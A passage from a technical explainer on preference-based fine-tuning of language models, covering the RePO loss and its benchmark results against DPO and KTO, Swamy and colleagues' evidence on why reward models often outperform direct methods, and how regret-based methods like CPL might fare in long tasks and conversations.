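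The first term is DPO's score for one step, and the second is PPL's penalty for the behaviour policy's later choices. With PPL's shortcut of using the recorded text as a single sample, the score at step t of a response with T steps is

$$S_t = \alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\mu(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}\right)$$

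The loss compares the sums of these scores for the two responses. When the behaviour policy is unknown, the RePO_det version uses PPL's deterministic labels, which remove μ from the formula. This also helps when the data come from a model family with a different tokenizer.

As with PPL, the changed weights may matter more than the policy labels. If each token counts as a step, the last token of a 100-token response affects the score about six times as much as the first, because it belongs to the future of every earlier token. In a maths solution, the last tokens usually contain the answer. Running DPO with the same weights would show how much of any gain comes from the weights.

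The main experiments also don't test Kim and colleagues' argument that people imagine how unfinished behaviour will continue, because the preference data consist of complete responses.

### What RePO achieved

For general helpfulness, Kim and colleagues collected responses to 16,000 prompts from four of Alibaba's open Qwen models. They describe the results as human preference alignment, but GPT-5-mini rated the responses. The highest-rated response to each prompt became the chosen one, and another response, picked at random, the rejected one. For maths, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make more than 60,000 comparisons.

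The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and compared RePO with DPO and four other direct methods. IPO drops the logistic preference model, RPO adds an imitation term, and TDPO adds a penalty on each token. KTO learns from responses individually labelled good or bad instead of from compared pairs. Arena-Hard measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to difficult prompts. The maths columns show the average accuracy on five tests, calculated from the individual results.

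| Method | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.4 | 25.4 | 39.7 | 51.3 |
| DPO | 23.4 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| IPO | 21.9 | 47.8 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| RPO | 17.7 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| TDPO | 14.5 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 30.4 | 63.9 | 48.6 | 61.3 |
| RePO | 27.1 | 60.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| RePO_det | 26.6 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |

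RePO clearly beats DPO, but KTO matches or beats RePO in every column. With the 4B model, KTO beat RePO on all five maths tests. RePO's maths average with that model was also slightly below those of RPO and TDPO, but this was because of AMC23, a test with only 40 questions. RePO did better than KTO on AlpacaEval, another test with an AI judge. Its length-corrected win rate there with the smaller model was 36.6%, compared with 34.7% for KTO and 23.9% for DPO.

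The maths comparison with DPO is less convincing than it looks. Kim and colleagues tuned settings only for the two versions of RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO's accuracy on the MATH test with the 4B model also varies within the paper, from 56.7% in the main comparison to 63.7% in an ablation, while RePO's is 65.5% in both. RePO's lead over DPO in the helpfulness experiments is better evidence, because every method used the same learning rate and the team tuned each method's own settings.

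The team repeated the maths tests with five random seeds. KTO again beat RePO on all five tests with the 4B model, and on three of the five with the 1.7B model. The seeds changed how the models sampled their answers, so these repeats don't measure variation between training runs.

RePO_det also worked on Llama models, which split text differently from Qwen models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions, it raised accuracy on MATH from 42.2% to 46.5% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.0% to 80.4%. DPO lowered accuracy on both. On two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, RePO_det matched or beat DPO on most tests.

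In one ablation, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 30,000 comparisons in which the complete version was preferred to the truncated one. This raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model and from 85.2% to 88.6% with the larger one. RePO's accuracy changed by less than half a point and remained higher than DPO's. They conclude that RePO already includes the preference for complete solutions that DPO has to learn from extra data.

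However, DPO also trained on about 50% more comparisons, and because its learning rate was low, more training of any kind might have improved it. Adding the same number of ordinary comparisons instead would distinguish between the two explanations. RePO's extra weight on late tokens could also produce this result without any connection to regret.

These experiments show that a loss derived from behaviour regret can work on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They didn't include CPL, PPL or reinforcement learning with a reward model, so they can't show whether dropping the reward model is better.

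### Why reward models often still win

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared training with a reward model and fresh samples to fitting the policy directly, under unusually controlled conditions. They began with the puzzling fact that several earlier studies had found the first method works better. The reward model is itself trained only on the human comparisons, so training on its scores can't add information about what people want.

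They proved that the two approaches should give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. If the best-fitting reward is a sum of log π̂ over the tokens, then π̂, the policy that direct training would find, is also the best policy for that reward, as in CPL's Proposition 1.

To test this, they trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The direct method was DPO on human comparisons. For the other method, they trained a reward model from the same starting model on the same comparisons. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, used the reward model to find the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings and differed only in their training pairs.

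When GPT-4o compared the summaries, the reward-model method won by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed roughly the same when Swamy and colleagues used smaller fractions of the human data. Both methods took the same number of training steps, so longer training didn't explain the gap. The reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human comparisons.

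The researchers tested six possible causes. The last column of the table considers whether each would also affect CPL.

| Proposed cause | What Swamy and colleagues found | Would it affect CPL? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model that saw only the original comparisons | Yes, if fresh samples help, because CPL uses fixed segments |
| Direct methods stay less close to the reference | The gap remained with the same regulariser on both sides | Yes, because actions missing from the data can gain probability |
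| Direct methods face a harder optimisation problem | Both used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the training prompts barely helped | Possibly |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data | A reward model still helped when all the data came from one policy | Possibly |
| Reward models generalise better | They predicted unseen comparisons better and chose better summaries from new samples | Probably, because CPL also scores behaviour by log-probabilities |
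| Good rewards are simpler than good policies | The gap almost vanished on tasks designed to remove this difference | Yes, especially in long tasks |

They favour the last explanation. Recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn to recognise quality, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well by that standard. DPO has to learn directly from the comparisons how to write. The two networks are the same size, but neural networks tend to find simple functions with less data, so the simpler task needs fewer comparisons. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

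Swamy and colleagues then predicted that the gap would disappear if writing became as easy as judging. When they used two-word summaries, with GPT-4o supplying the labels, the reward model improved the DPO policy by only about one point. In another test, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A model can judge by this score only if it has learned the human summary, in which case it can also write that summary. The reward model gave no improvement in this test.

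Two-word summaries may also shrink the gap by leaving every method less room to improve. That objection is weaker for ROUGE-L, because extra DPO training still raised the score slightly. All the evidence comes from summarisation with fairly small models, and the researchers acknowledge that the other causes may contribute.

### Another possible cause: which tokens a response uses

The fifth cause in the table needs explaining because both networks start from the same model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the score of another. When the score comes from the policy's own probabilities, this change depends partly on whether the responses use the same tokens.

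Suppose a simplified model trains only its output layer, and two tokens each have a probability of 10% in two similar contexts. The term that compares them is about 0.8 if they are the same token and about −0.2 if they are different. Raising the score of "great" in one response therefore raises "great" in the other but tends to lower "excellent", although the words mean nearly the same thing. In a reward model with a separate output for quality, the effect of one response on another doesn't have to depend on whether their tokens match.

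CPL would share this weakness if its actions were tokens. But when a robot-arm policy has a Gaussian output, raising the probability of one movement also raises that of similar movements, so results from language models may overstate the problem for robots.

### Would CPL face the same disadvantage?

Swamy and colleagues argue that converting between a policy and Q-values takes only a logarithm or an exponential, whereas getting either from a reward means solving the whole task. A method that fits a policy or a Q-function directly therefore has to learn something harder to learn than a reward. This applies to CPL and may also apply to IPL, whose network has to represent Q-values even though its loss compares rewards. But IPL can learn part of what it needs from unlabelled transitions.

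Swamy and colleagues also give the example of a maze, where the reward is much simpler than the best policy. If their explanation is right, the gap should grow in tasks that require long plans, which are the tasks CPL was designed for.

CPL nevertheless matched or beat P-IQL on most of Hejna and colleagues' robot-arm tasks. The labels may explain this apparent conflict. They were based on regret, so P-IQL's reward network had to learn the optimal advantage. As with ROUGE-L, judging was about as hard as acting, and there was no simpler standard for a reward model to learn. P-IQL also couldn't use fresh samples because it trained offline.

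If this is right, a reward model's advantage depends on how people judge. When they compare complete responses to the same prompt, a reward model can learn a simple measure of quality. When they compare short clips from a long task by regret, their labels already reflect the plan, so the reward model loses much of its advantage. Nobody has yet tested this by training CPL and an online reward-model method on the same long task with both kinds of labels.

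### Conversations, agents and use in practice

Such a test could use conversations or agents that browse the web and run software. Hejna and colleagues proposed using CPL to fine-tune on several turns of dialogue, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models. Rafailov and colleagues also suggested extending DPO to conversations and agents, but their experiments used single responses, as did those on RePO and those of Swamy and colleagues.

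The choice of preference model would matter more in a conversation, because users' replies depend partly on luck. Suppose the assistant asks what appears on the laptop's screen. One user copies out the exact error message, and another says they don't know. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, in which the values cancel, relies on each action having one known result. When replies are uncertain, the total reward contains an extra term for how much better or worse each reply was than expected. DPO's loss omits this term, so if a judge compared whole conversations by outcome, training would partly reward the assistant for having a helpful user. A judge who follows regret would rate the question the same in both cases, and CPL's loss would fit those judgments exactly. However, the tunnel experiments left it unclear whether people judge this way.

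Regret-based training remains mainly a research method. DPO is common, but developers can use it without accepting any claim about regret. Swamy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the most capable models almost always came from a two-stage process, in which developers train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning on fresh samples. For reasoning tasks, developers increasingly use programs that check whether an answer is correct instead of human comparisons. Kim and colleagues present RePO as a method for tasks where no such check exists.
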